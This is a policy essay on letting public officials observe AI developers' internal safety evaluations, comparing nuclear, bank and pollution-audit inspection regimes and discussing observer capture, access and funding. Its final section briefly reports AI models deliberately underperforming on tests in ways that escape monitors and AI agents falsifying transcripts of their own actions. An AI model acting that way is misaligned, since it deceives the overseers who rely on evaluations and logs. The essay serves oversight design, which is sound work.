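A companion rule, 10 C.F.R. 19.14, lets inspectors speak with workers alone. The NRC's *Presence of representatives of licensees and regulated entities, and workers during inspections* states that they "may consult privately with workers" during an inspection. The clause giving inspectors employee-like access to reactors also appears in Part 76 of the federal regulations (eCFR), which covers uranium enrichment plants.

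Section 50.70 leaves out two things that an AI regulator would need. It doesn't require the company to tell the inspector when a particular test will take place, and it sets no penalty of its own for keeping her out. A resident inspector can manage without notice because she is at the plant every day and can ask. The lack of a separate penalty matters less for reactors because the company needs the NRC's licence to run one, while AI developers in the United States need no such licence.

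### How a bank inspection differs

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's most significant banks, sends teams to those banks for a limited time to examine a defined subject. One type of visit, the internal model investigation, is quite similar to observing an AI evaluation. Banks can apply to use their own mathematical models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. A low risk estimate saves the bank money, so the bank has much the same conflict of interest as an AI developer testing its own product.

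The ECB's *Guide to on-site inspections and internal model investigations* (2018) lists several ways to examine such a model. Inspectors can ask the bank to test it under various hypothetical and historical market conditions, which limits the bank's freedom to choose an easy test. They can also do a "walk-through" to check that the bank follows the process it has reported. If the results are poor, the ECB can bar the model from certain portfolios, change its parameters or withhold permission until the bank fixes it.

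The terms of entry for bank inspections are more formal than those at a nuclear plant. The ECB specifies the subject and purpose in advance, though it can change the scope during the inspection. It normally gives at least five working days' notice, and often a few weeks, but can arrive unannounced if the "proper conduct and efficiency of the inspection" require it. The bank should provide a lockable room near the area under inspection, with workstations, telephones and internet access.

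Inspectors get read-only access to all relevant computer systems and must refuse any access that would let them change documents or data. They follow the bank's rules on security and data protection as far as the inspection allows, and the bank should not misuse those rules to obstruct them. They can demand explanations from employees of any seniority. The bank may have to appoint a senior contact person to arrange interviews and documents, but any inspector can approach other employees directly and meet them without the contact person.

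An AI law should copy the read-only rule. If an observer can alter files, the company can blame her for a bad result, and she may later have to prove that she didn't spoil the test. Read-only access also has to cover the raw material. An observer who sees a summary screen but not the prompts, the discarded runs or the elicitation software learns little more than she would from the company's written report.

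The ECB's usual notice period of five working days is harder to recommend, because the AI Security Institute's quickest automated tests take less time than that to run. A team could repeat a careless evaluation before the inspectors arrived and show them only the second attempt. Notice gives people time to find the right staff and documents, but the regulator should be free to skip it whenever it likes, as the NRC is.

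### What an AI law would have to add

An observer needs access to the developer's computer systems as well as its building. A nuclear inspector can examine a pump in person, but much of an AI evaluation consists of programs running on remote servers, perhaps overnight, while staff discuss the results in a messaging channel. The observer therefore needs accounts that give access to the test code, the logs, the scores as they come in, and the conversations in which people decide what to do about them.

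Copying the NRC's phrase about "regular" employees could give the regulator's observer too little access, because a regular employee of an AI company may not have access to an unreleased model or to the records of its dangerous-capability tests. Charnock and colleagues offer a better comparison by proposing that private evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments or as senior alignment researchers. They would also have the developer grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with the evaluator. A statute could adopt both terms and let the regulator decide whether the reason is good enough.

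The law should also require the developer to notify the regulator of upcoming evaluations. Even a resident observer with full access could miss an evaluation that a small team starts on a Friday evening. The developer should share its testing plan when it chooses which risks to test for, keep a testing calendar that the observer can see, and promptly report changes and repeat runs. A fixed waiting period before every test would slow the developer for little benefit, so the law should require a wait only before the few tests that the regulator has said it must attend.

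Employees need protection that covers ordinary conversation. California's SB 53, which regulates developers of the most powerful models, is a start. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the law bars retaliation against California-based employees responsible for managing risk if they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors or certain colleagues. California also protects employees more generally when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law.

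Much of what an observer wants to hear is neither clearly a catastrophic danger nor clearly a violation. A tester might tell her, for example, that the team had planned three weeks of elicitation and got one, and he may not know whether the law protects him for mentioning it. A right of observation should protect any honest answer to the observer's questions. It should also let her speak to him alone, as the NRC's rule does.

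The penalty for refusing observers must be large enough to deter refusal. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for failures such as not reporting an incident or not following the company's own published safety framework. Its stricter duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so one maximum fine is less than 0.2 percent of such a developer's annual revenue. A company about to release a valuable model might well pay that to keep observers out. Disregarding any test the regulator was not allowed to observe would be more effective, but only where the developer needs the regulator to accept the test.

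### Which AI laws let an official watch

As of December 2026, the main AI laws and agreements let governments receive a developer's results, test its models or have private bodies check its work. None of the laws and agreements discussed below expressly gives a public official the right to watch the developer's own evaluation, although European law comes fairly close.

Under Article 91 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, which are models that can do a wide range of tasks. This includes the documentation the Act requires developers to keep and anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. The Commission can fine developers for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

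The second power is to test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model to investigate Europe-wide risks, or to assess compliance where the documents were insufficient. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. When the aim is to assess compliance, the AI Office evaluates the model only after the documents have proved inadequate. That order makes sense for testing, but it doesn't suit observation, because the developer's own evaluation is probably over by then.

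Detailed rules on this power took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) provides for access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and to the infrastructure that hosts it. Access can extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and the developer may not impose technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can keep a model off the market in urgent cases where the model threatens serious damage and the Commission has preliminary grounds to find a violation.

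An official with employee-level access might be able to see a good deal of the developer's own testing. But the Commission gets that access to run its own evaluation, and the access provisions don't oblige the developer to let anyone attend the developer's evaluations. Article 92 also allows the AI Office to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing before requesting access. The developer could respond by inviting officials to watch its tests, but it could also just answer their questions.

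The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, relies on private evaluators. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of its safety chapter. A signatory must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each new frontier model, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The evaluators should have adequate access, staff and computing power, and the Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days with the model before release. These terms are generous for independent testing, but they give public officials no right to observe the developer's own evaluations.

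Meta declined to sign and must show compliance another way. The Commission's guidelines warn that such companies may face more demands for information and access to evaluate their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. A right to observe could come with the same incentive, so that developers that let officials watch would face fewer demands.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the models they use internally, normally every three months. They must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state receives only the developer's conclusions, so it learns that an evaluation was bad only if the developer recognises the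 problem.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, in Kodama and Chen's account, is broadly similar. It requires a more detailed framework and allows only 72 hours for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by adding the annual private audit. Charnock and colleagues quote a provision that also requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. An auditor might ask to watch an evaluation as part of that work, but would do so as the company's contractor.

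Two other California bills concern private oversight of AI developers. SB 813, in its original 2025 form, would have had the state designate private bodies to certify developers. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a channel for reporting their misconduct. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, noted in a 2026 essay that California had just joined the few states using independent verification organisations. The federal FRONTIER bill also relies on such organisations. These measures regulate the people who check developers, but do not provide for government officials to attend the evaluations.

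The remaining arrangements are voluntary. Six technology companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 that covers internal controls and an external auditor, the Associated Press reported. The British and US testing institutes need developers' agreement even to get a model. In 2024 the US institute, then under an earlier name, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release so that it could do its own testing.

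| Measure | Position in December 2026 | What it provides | Can a public official watch the developer's own evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | In force | Documents and information | No, receives results |
| EU AI Act, Article 92, with the 2026 rules | In force | Official testing, with access up to an employee's level | Not expressly; tests the model |
| EU Code of Practice | In force for signatories | Testing by private evaluators | No |
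| California SB 53 | In force | Published framework, risk summaries, incident reports | No, receives results |
| California SB 813 | As first proposed in 2025 | Certification by private bodies | No |
| California AB 1405 | As proposed in 2025 | Register of private auditors | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Published framework and annual private audit | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Published framework and incident reports | No, receives results |
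| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill | Private verification | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls and an external auditor | No |
| British and US institutes' agreements | Voluntary | Official testing of models | Only if the developer invites it |

The draft SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside the companies, is the most promising US proposal for observation. But it should state explicitly that the evaluators can attend the developer's own tests. Otherwise a company could give them office space and a model to test, but still run its own evaluations without them.

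### Should the observer be an official at all?

Leicht thinks the government should get outsiders into the laboratories but should not send its own staff. He doubts that the government has the expertise, and he expects agencies to keep fighting over control of AI policy, so skills built up in one might be wasted when another wins. Private evaluators already know the companies' people and habits. If officials joined a company's messaging channel, he predicts, "the channel would go quiet". He also considers it too intrusive for officials to sit inside private companies, and compares the arrangement to the Chinese Communist Party's practice.

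The worry about silence is reasonable, but it applies to some extent to any outsider who reports to the government, as Leicht wants his evaluators to do. His worry about political interference is more serious, since an official with access to everything could pass on commercial plans or harass a company that the administration dislikes. His short-term plan offers little protection against this. The White House would tell the companies that it wanted evaluators admitted, and phone them when it wanted something done. Leicht admits that this is objectionable and would prefer legislation. A civil servant with a narrow statutory right and a duty of secrecy would probably be better insulated from politics than a private evaluator whose access depends on a phone call from the White House.

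Article 92 lets the Commission appoint outside experts to work on its behalf, and a law on observation could adopt the same compromise. The regulator would hold the right of entry and could let a private specialist use it when its own staff lacked the knowledge. Leicht concedes that the government would need some capacity to oversee private evaluators in any case, since they could become too friendly with the companies.

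### Trade secrets, leaks and legal exposure

Developers have good reasons to be wary of visitors. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that people working on site will come across more sensitive information than remote testers do, sometimes by accident. They suggest vetting visitors, supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated operations and limiting what they can take off the premises. They also argue that, for the most sensitive systems, a visit can be safer than remote access because the company can put physical controls in place.

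It is easier to limit access to company information for an observer than for a general review of the company. To judge an evaluation, the observer needs the test tasks, the prompts, the elicitation methods and the results. She seldom needs a copy of the weights or the full details of how the model was trained. The company could give her a laptop that displays the necessary records but cannot export them, and show her the more sensitive ones only in a supervised room. If the team trains the model further to draw out a dangerous ability, she has to see that training too, but she can do so without learning how the company originally trained the model.

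These safeguards also let the company watch the observer. A log of every file she opens protects against theft, but it also shows the evaluation team which test she doubts. An employee who supervises her in a secure room will hear her questions. If she takes notes on a company laptop, the people she is writing about may be able to read them. The Commission's 2026 rules address part of this by letting the Commission require a developer to switch off logging of the Commission's access to a model, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

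Switching off the log makes a later leak harder to trace. For observation, it would be better to keep the log but deny the evaluation team access to it. The regulator could hold it and open it with the company only when one of them suspects a leak. Supervision should stop at the door of the secure room, and interviews should take place without the company present. The observer's working notes should stay on the regulator's equipment, with technical secrets left out or kept in a safe on site. The NRC follows the same principle by keeping its own communication equipment in its private office.

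The nuclear rules also show how to protect proprietary information by restricting who accompanies the inspector rather than excluding the inspector. A workers' representative may accompany an NRC inspector on some visits. In areas with proprietary information, the representative must be someone the company has already authorised to enter, according to FindLaw's *Presence of representatives of licensees and regulated entities, and workers during inspections*.

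Leaks to rivals are harder to prevent, because an observer who visits one developer in March and another in May will remember what she saw at the first, whatever laptop she used. The ECB relies on a duty of professional secrecy that continues after its staff leave, and requires outside consultants to sign individual confidentiality agreements. It shares confidential data only with people who need it. The Commission binds its appointed AI experts to confidentiality and can dismiss one who fails to protect business secrets. A regulator can also require a cooling-off period before an observer takes a job with a competitor, and can avoid sending the same person to close rivals in quick succession.

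A competitor might also learn secrets from the regulator's own files. Under the Commission's rules, a developer facing a possible fine can see the evidence against it, which may include documents from other companies. The developer gets versions with the secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the full documents, and they may not share the contents with the developer. Any of them who takes a job with the developer or a competitor during the investigation, or in the three years after it, must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the files. The Commission can still withhold a document in exceptional cases.

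Another concern is legal exposure. Charnock and colleagues expect developers to worry that visitors will uncover improprieties, and recommend agreeing in advance on how to publish findings, redact sensitive information and handle legally binding demands for disclosure. Such an agreement may reassure a company that invites private evaluators, but a regulator cannot offer as much because its job includes acting on violations. If an observer sees a company conceal a dangerous result, the company has no good claim to immunity.

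The company has a better case for keeping the observer's notes out of private lawsuits. If anyone suing the company could obtain them, its lawyers would tell staff not to voice doubts in front of her, and she would learn less. A law could bar private litigants from using the notes while leaving the regulator free to act on them. The company's own records should remain as open to the courts as before. Otherwise, the company could shield an embarrassing document by showing it to the observer.

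## Choosing observers and keeping them independent

A regulator with the right to attend a company's evaluations must decide whom to send. An observer needs months to learn how the company works, including who really makes the decisions and how much effort the team puts into an ordinary test. During those months she also gets to know the staff and hears their reasons for doing things as they do, and she may come to share their idea of what is normal. Writers on regulation use the term "capture" for a regulator's or evaluator's drift towards the interests or outlook of the company it oversees. Capture can happen without a bribe, and the person affected may not notice it.

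A newcomer has no such attachment, but she also knows less and can't tell, for example, whether a team is spending less time than usual on elicitation.

### Three ways to staff an observation

One option is to station a resident inspector at the developer, as regulators do at American nuclear plants. A resident can compare how staff behave during an important test with how they behave on an ordinary day. Her presence also distorts their behaviour less over time, since few people can keep up a performance for years. But she is the observer most exposed to capture by the developer, and she is usually a generalist, who may not be able to judge a specialised test.

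A visiting team of specialists, like those the European Central Bank sends to examine banks' models, stays for weeks and concentrates on one subject. A specialist in cyber evaluations who visited five AI developers in a year could compare how hard each works at elicitation, which no resident observer could do. Visitors form fewer attachments, but they depend on others to tell them where to look, and the company usually knows when they are coming.

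The regulator can also hire outside experts with skills it cannot recruit or keep on its own staff. Many of them have worked for the industry and hope to do so again. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes experts appointed by a public authority from those picked by the company. Both want to be chosen again, which gives publicly appointed experts a reason to be careful and company-picked experts a reason to be lenient. In practice, the paper adds, many publicly appointed auditors also have conflicts of interest, for instance because they work as consultants too. The paper describes how nine industries arrange their auditing but does not measure which arrangement works best.

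A regulator can combine these approaches. The resident observer can tell a visiting specialist which tests the team has been arguing about. The specialist, who will leave in two weeks, can then write the criticism that the resident would find awkward to write.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on how to keep hired experts honest comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran with the state's pollution regulator and described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The 473 plants in the experiment, most of them textile factories, had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and reported the results to the plant and the regulator.

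This system had sensible safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off firms that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. Yet plants outside the reform reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Rotation is a standard remedy for capture, but the three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting, probably because each new auditor had the same reason to please the plant as the last one.

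The researchers changed four things for about half of the plants, which they chose at random:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work and left a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits went back unannounced to re-measure a random 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days later.
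- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants under the old system, to show how inaccurate the usual reports were. For airborne particles, 7 percent of the auditors' readings at these plants were over the legal limit, compared with 59 percent of the colleges' readings. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, compared with 19 percent of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

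The reform cut these false reports by about 80 percent, but auditors at the reformed plants still reported suspiciously many particle readings just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the reformed plants. This is the most useful detail for a regulator because it means that the same firms reported more truthfully when they had a reason to, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

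Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues argue that plants cleaned up where they expected an accurate report to lead to a penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half. The average effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting, because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers cap the most extreme readings, the estimated fall shrinks to 0.14 or 0.11, though they give good reasons to think those readings are genuine.

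Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The accuracy bonus may have had an effect, since auditors' pollution readings at the reformed plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other plants when it began. But every reformed plant got the bonus at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have caused the rise. The researchers also argue persuasively that the changes depend on one another, though the experiment did not test this. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can keep the higher fee and still sell the plant a good report. If the plant still chooses its auditor, an auditor can benefit from a reputation for leniency even with some checks.

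Gujarat's regulator later required random assignment and double-checking of auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* partly credits the researchers, who kept promoting their findings within Indian government agencies. A regulator that adopts only some of the four changes has no good reason to expect the full 80 percent.

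Applying the results to AI is also harder because no instrument measures whether a company's staff tried hard enough at elicitation, so a second team can't repeat the reading as it could at a factory chimney. The nearest equivalent would be to keep the logs and notes from every observed evaluation and give a random sample to a second expert, who would judge the company's work without knowing the first observer's conclusions. The two experts would sometimes disagree honestly. A bonus for agreement would therefore be a mistake, since it would reward observers for guessing what their colleagues will say.

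Duflo and colleagues also caution that when an auditor needs a long time to learn about a client, it may be better to assign the auditor for more than a year. An observer would surely need a long time to learn about an AI developer.

### Experience of the work and experience of one company

The Gujarat auditors were all certified, so the experiment provides little evidence about who makes a good observer. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 factories that supply international brands, checking working conditions against a code of conduct. In a 2021 summary, they report that audit teams recorded fewer violations when they had visited the supplier before, had less experience or training, were all male, or were paid by the supplier rather than the buyer.

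These are correlations, so they deserve less weight than the results of the Gujarat experiment. A team might record fewer violations on a return visit because the supplier had corrected the earlier ones. Nobody re-inspected the factories to check the counts, so a longer list might in some cases reflect an overzealous team. But the result on payment agrees with the experiment, which makes it more credible.

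If the other results hold, they make the dilemma about familiarity easier to resolve. Observers with more general experience tend to find more, but those with more experience of the particular supplier tend to find less. The best observer would then be someone who has watched many evaluations elsewhere and is new to this company. A regulator that relies on resident observers could come close to this by adding an experienced newcomer to each important observation and asking her to write down her impressions before she hears the resident's explanations.

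An observer can be independent without being hostile. In another 2016 study, the same researchers found that suppliers improved their working conditions more when auditors were highly trained and when monitoring was cooperative, and most when both were true.

### Capture at the New York Fed

Public officials may become deferential to the companies they oversee, even though they have no client to please. The best-documented case is at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of the largest American banks and has stationed examiners inside them.

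In 2009, after the financial crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why the bank's supervisors had not done more to prevent it. Beim's report found that staff were afraid to contradict their superiors and weakened their findings to reach consensus. Supervisors also deferred too readily to the banks they oversaw. One interviewee reported seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended recruiting people who would speak up, even if some of them proved disruptive. He relied on interviews conducted after the crisis, when everyone knew which warnings had mattered, but so many insiders had little apparent reason to invent an unflattering account of their own workplace.

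Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, was one of the specialists the New York Fed recruited after the crisis. It assigned her to Goldman Sachs in late 2011 and dismissed her about seven months later. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, and in September 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* released parts of the recordings. In one, Fed officials discuss a deal in which Goldman helped the Spanish bank Santander look better capitalised. The senior official on the team called it "legal but shady". After the team met Goldman to ask about the deal, one of his colleagues suggested assuring Goldman that their questions were not meant as criticism.

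Segarra's own dispute was over her finding that Goldman lacked an adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said that her superiors pressed her to change the finding and dismissed her when she refused. The New York Fed rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and said it had dismissed her entirely because of her performance. Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts. A federal judge threw out Segarra's lawsuit in 2014 without deciding whether Goldman's policy was adequate. The law she sued under protected employees who reported violations of a law or regulation, and the Fed guidance she accused Goldman of ignoring did not count as either.

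A few excerpts chosen by journalists cannot settle why the Fed dismissed Segarra. She could have been right about Goldman and still have been a poor employee. The conversation about Santander doesn't depend on her reliability, though. The officials understood the deal well enough to dislike it, but they were unwilling to press their objections. More expertise would not have helped, and neither would rotation, since Segarra had only just arrived.

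A regulator has to protect its observers from their own managers as well as from the company. It could have each observer file her finding before she discusses it with her managers. They could still overrule her, since a new observer is often wrong, but they would have to give their reasons in writing and leave her version on file.

### Rotation, objectivity reviews and job bars

The NRC limits a resident inspector's stay at one plant to seven years unless it grants an extension, according to its *Calendar Year 2018 Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metric Report*. Residents also had to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site, and managers had to visit every fully qualified inspector once a year to review her performance and objectivity. The NRC reported full compliance with all three rules in 2018. This shows that the transfers, visits and reviews took place, but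 not whether the inspectors were objective or whether any review had ever found one who wasn't.

The week at another site costs little and probably does more good than its length suggests. An inspector who sees a second plant repair a leak at once may stop accepting that hers takes a month. But seven years is a long time to resist the outlook of the people one works beside. The NRC accepts this partly because a resident who rotates out takes her knowledge with her, and her post may stay vacant. After the failures at the Davis-Besse plant, the agency began to track how much of the year each site had its inspectors in place. The average in 2018 was 98.6 percent. One site fell below the 90 percent threshold after its resident took a job at headquarters.

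Bank regulators worry more about the examiner's next employer. Under US federal law, a senior examiner must wait a year after leaving the regulator before accepting pay from a bank she examined. The rule applies if she had continuing, broad responsibility for that bank during at least two of her last twelve months in the job. It covers consulting as well as employment, and an examiner who breaks it can be fined and banned from the industry. In 2016 the Federal Reserve extended the rule to more of its supervisory posts.

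This rule removes the most obvious temptation, which is to go easy on a bank and take a job there a few months later. But the examiner can still join a rival bank immediately, so she has a reason to be known across the industry as easy to work with. A longer or broader ban would reduce that incentive, but it would also discourage good people from becoming examiners. None of these rules prevents cultural capture, in which an examiner comes to think like a banker even though she never wants to work for a bank.

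### Who could observe an AI developer

Few people outside the AI companies could do this work. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI companies, estimates that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise has probably met staff from the companies.

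METR has disclosed that its free use of AI companies' products and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. It shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff, and people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy for weighing possible bias against the skills it needs. Readers who know about such ties can discount a report, but they cannot tell by how much.

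The Gujarat remedies would work less well in such a small field. Suppose there are 30 evaluation organisations and only six can judge a cyber evaluation. If two of those six have close ties to the developer and another already works inside it, the regulator has three left. Choosing among them at random would still stop the developer from picking the most lenient. But each of the three would expect to return soon, and would know the developer's staff well after a few rounds.

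Evaluators can also depend on a company that pays them nothing. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, but got four and had to narrow its assessment. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, according to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that complains too much may not get access to the next model. A statutory right of entry would remove much of this power.

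Observers can also depend on developers for money. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that most current proposals for private verification let developers choose and pay the organisations that certify them. The federal FRONTIER bill is one such proposal, and Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme under which the state may approve up to five such organisations. Accenture, Anthropic's paid evaluator, also has other business with the company. Duflo and colleagues note that an auditor with few competitors has more reputation to protect, which may make it more careful. They add that recent American experience shows concern for reputation is not enough without oversight, even in very concentrated markets.

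Developers can fund the observers as long as they do not control the money. Nuclear plants and banks already pay fees that fund their regulators, but they cannot choose their inspector or withhold the fee after a bad report. An AI regulator could charge the large developers a levy, assign the observers itself and pay them a fixed rate whatever they find. The levy should also cover computing power and model access, so that observers don't need gifts from the companies they assess. The Gujarat researchers raised the money for their central fund themselves, so they did not test a levy. A powerful industry might also lobby to keep a levy small.

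Permanent officials should probably do some of the work. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model evaluations, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings, and leave much of the rest to private evaluators under public oversight. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees for this, though they call the figure rough. The US testing center's budget is far too small for that. For now, a small group of officials could choose the observers, lead the visits and sign the findings, and borrow outside specialists for the parts they cannot judge themselves.

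Observers should rotate faster than nuclear inspectors do. A reactor changes slowly, so an inspector's knowledge of it stays useful for years, whereas an AI developer may replace its models and tests within months. The regulator therefore loses less technical knowledge when it moves an observer, though it still loses her knowledge of the people. Two or three years at one developer seems a reasonable starting point, with a few months' overlap between successive observers, but no study supports a particular figure. Restricting which developers an observer can work for afterward is more awkward, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and barring her from all of them would shut her out of much of her profession. Barring her for a year from those she had observed, and paying her for that year, would be a small expense compared with losing good candidates.

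### Insurers instead of hired auditors

AI Frontiers proposes a different solution to the payment problem. The law would require developers to carry liability insurance, and insurers would assess the risks with their own capital at stake. Unlike an auditor, who keeps the fee even after overlooking a danger, an insurer may have to pay for the damage. LawAI, a legal research organisation, adds that insurers want to reduce risk so they can attract customers with lower premiums, and that any further reduction after they sell a policy saves them money. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and install devices that monitor how people drive.

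This is an advantage over an auditor whom the developer pays, since the insurer wants to hear bad news before it sets the price. But the insurer needs access to get that news. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers cannot see which models their customers use, how they govern them, or whether their claimed safety controls exist. CSIS is writing about businesses that use AI, but an insurer would have similar trouble with a developer unless it had the right to inspect it. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and in that time insurers learned to price the risk but did little to reduce it and never developed the means to verify their customers' security.

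The incentive also stops at the amount the insurer can lose. Suppose a developer has $10 billion of cover and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $10 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Insurance therefore does least to prevent the worst disasters, which are the main reason for watching AI developers so closely.

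Trout (2024) proposes that the government replace the insurer, covering developers against disasters and charging each a premium that reflects its risk. A government can absorb far larger losses than a private company and could change the premium to influence how developers behave. Trout concedes that governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe either. Someone would also have to judge each developer's risk to set its premium, and developers would have strong reasons to lobby over it.

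Insurance also has advocates with a stake in it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work? (2025)* lists its author at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though the author states that the company did not fund the research. Private insurers or governments that provide cover will need people who can tell a thorough evaluation from a careless one, and will have to look for them among the same few dozen organisations.

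## Choosing what to watch, when, and how much

Only a few dozen organisations could supply observers, so a regulator will not have someone present at every AI evaluation, or even for the whole of one. The most thorough evaluations last several weeks, and programs run unattended for much of that time. The regulator has to decide which parts its observer should see in person and which it can check at least as well from records or by repeating a test.

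### What an observer could notice at each stage

In the earlier example, a company wants to know whether its new model could help an unskilled attacker break into a power utility's computers. While the team is choosing which risks to test, someone may suggest a route to harm that the others then drop, perhaps because testing it would take a month. The written plan lists only the routes the team kept, so an observer has to be in the meeting to learn which route was dropped and why. To find routes that nobody in the room thought of, the regulator would have to ask separate experts to draw up their own list.

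While building the tests, the team may abandon a task that proved awkward to set up, or allow the model too few steps to finish. An observer can ask about such choices as the team makes them. But many design faults can be found without an observer. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reports Anthropic's November 2026 warning that a model may refuse a harmful request at first and comply after several follow-up questions. A test that stops after one question would miss this, but anyone could spot the problem by reading the test plan. Other faults can't be detected even by watching the team work. If the test questions appeared in the model's training data, the model may recognise them, which can make it look better behaved on a test of conduct, or more able on a test of skill, than it is. Checking for this requires searching the training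 data or writing new questions.

Weak elicitation is easier for an expert observer to notice. She can see whether the team tries a second approach after the first fails, and whether it stops because it has run out of ideas or only because it has run out of time. The logs record how many attempts the team made and how much computing power it used, but not the ideas it discussed and never tried. Neither the logs nor the observer can show how much of the model's ability the team failed to draw out. A second team working on the same model might show this by getting further than the first, but it could also fail if the model deliberately underperforms. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its Astra model, when prompted to, can do this in ways that escape even monitors built to detect it.

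During the test runs, the main thing to look for is a discarded run. A run may crash, or a team member may stop one that is going badly and start again, and the report may include only the completed runs. Some discards are legitimate, since servers do fail. An observer who is present can ask why a run stopped before anyone has had time to prepare a more acceptable explanation. But she can't attend every run, and a log of every start is a much better way to count them. The regulator can compare the number of runs started with the number reported, and check both against the computing time the company used.

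A regulator should not assume that the log is complete. Charnock and colleagues report that when METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they estimated that about 10 percent of the AI agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because of technical resets and early terminations. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they reviewed, the investigators found that agents had used techniques to falsify the record of their own actions.

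During grading, someone may change the scoring. Suppose the plan treats 6 solved tasks out of 20 as a sign of danger, and the model solves 7. A team member then argues that two of the tasks were unrealistically easy, and the score becomes 5 out of 18. He may be right. A dated copy of the plan will show the change, but only someone who was present earlier would know whether he doubted those two tasks before he saw the score. Watching is of little use when a language model does the grading. Kumari notes that such graders may overlook harmful information, or favour longer answers or models made by the same company. Human experts would have to regrade a sample of the answers to find such errors.

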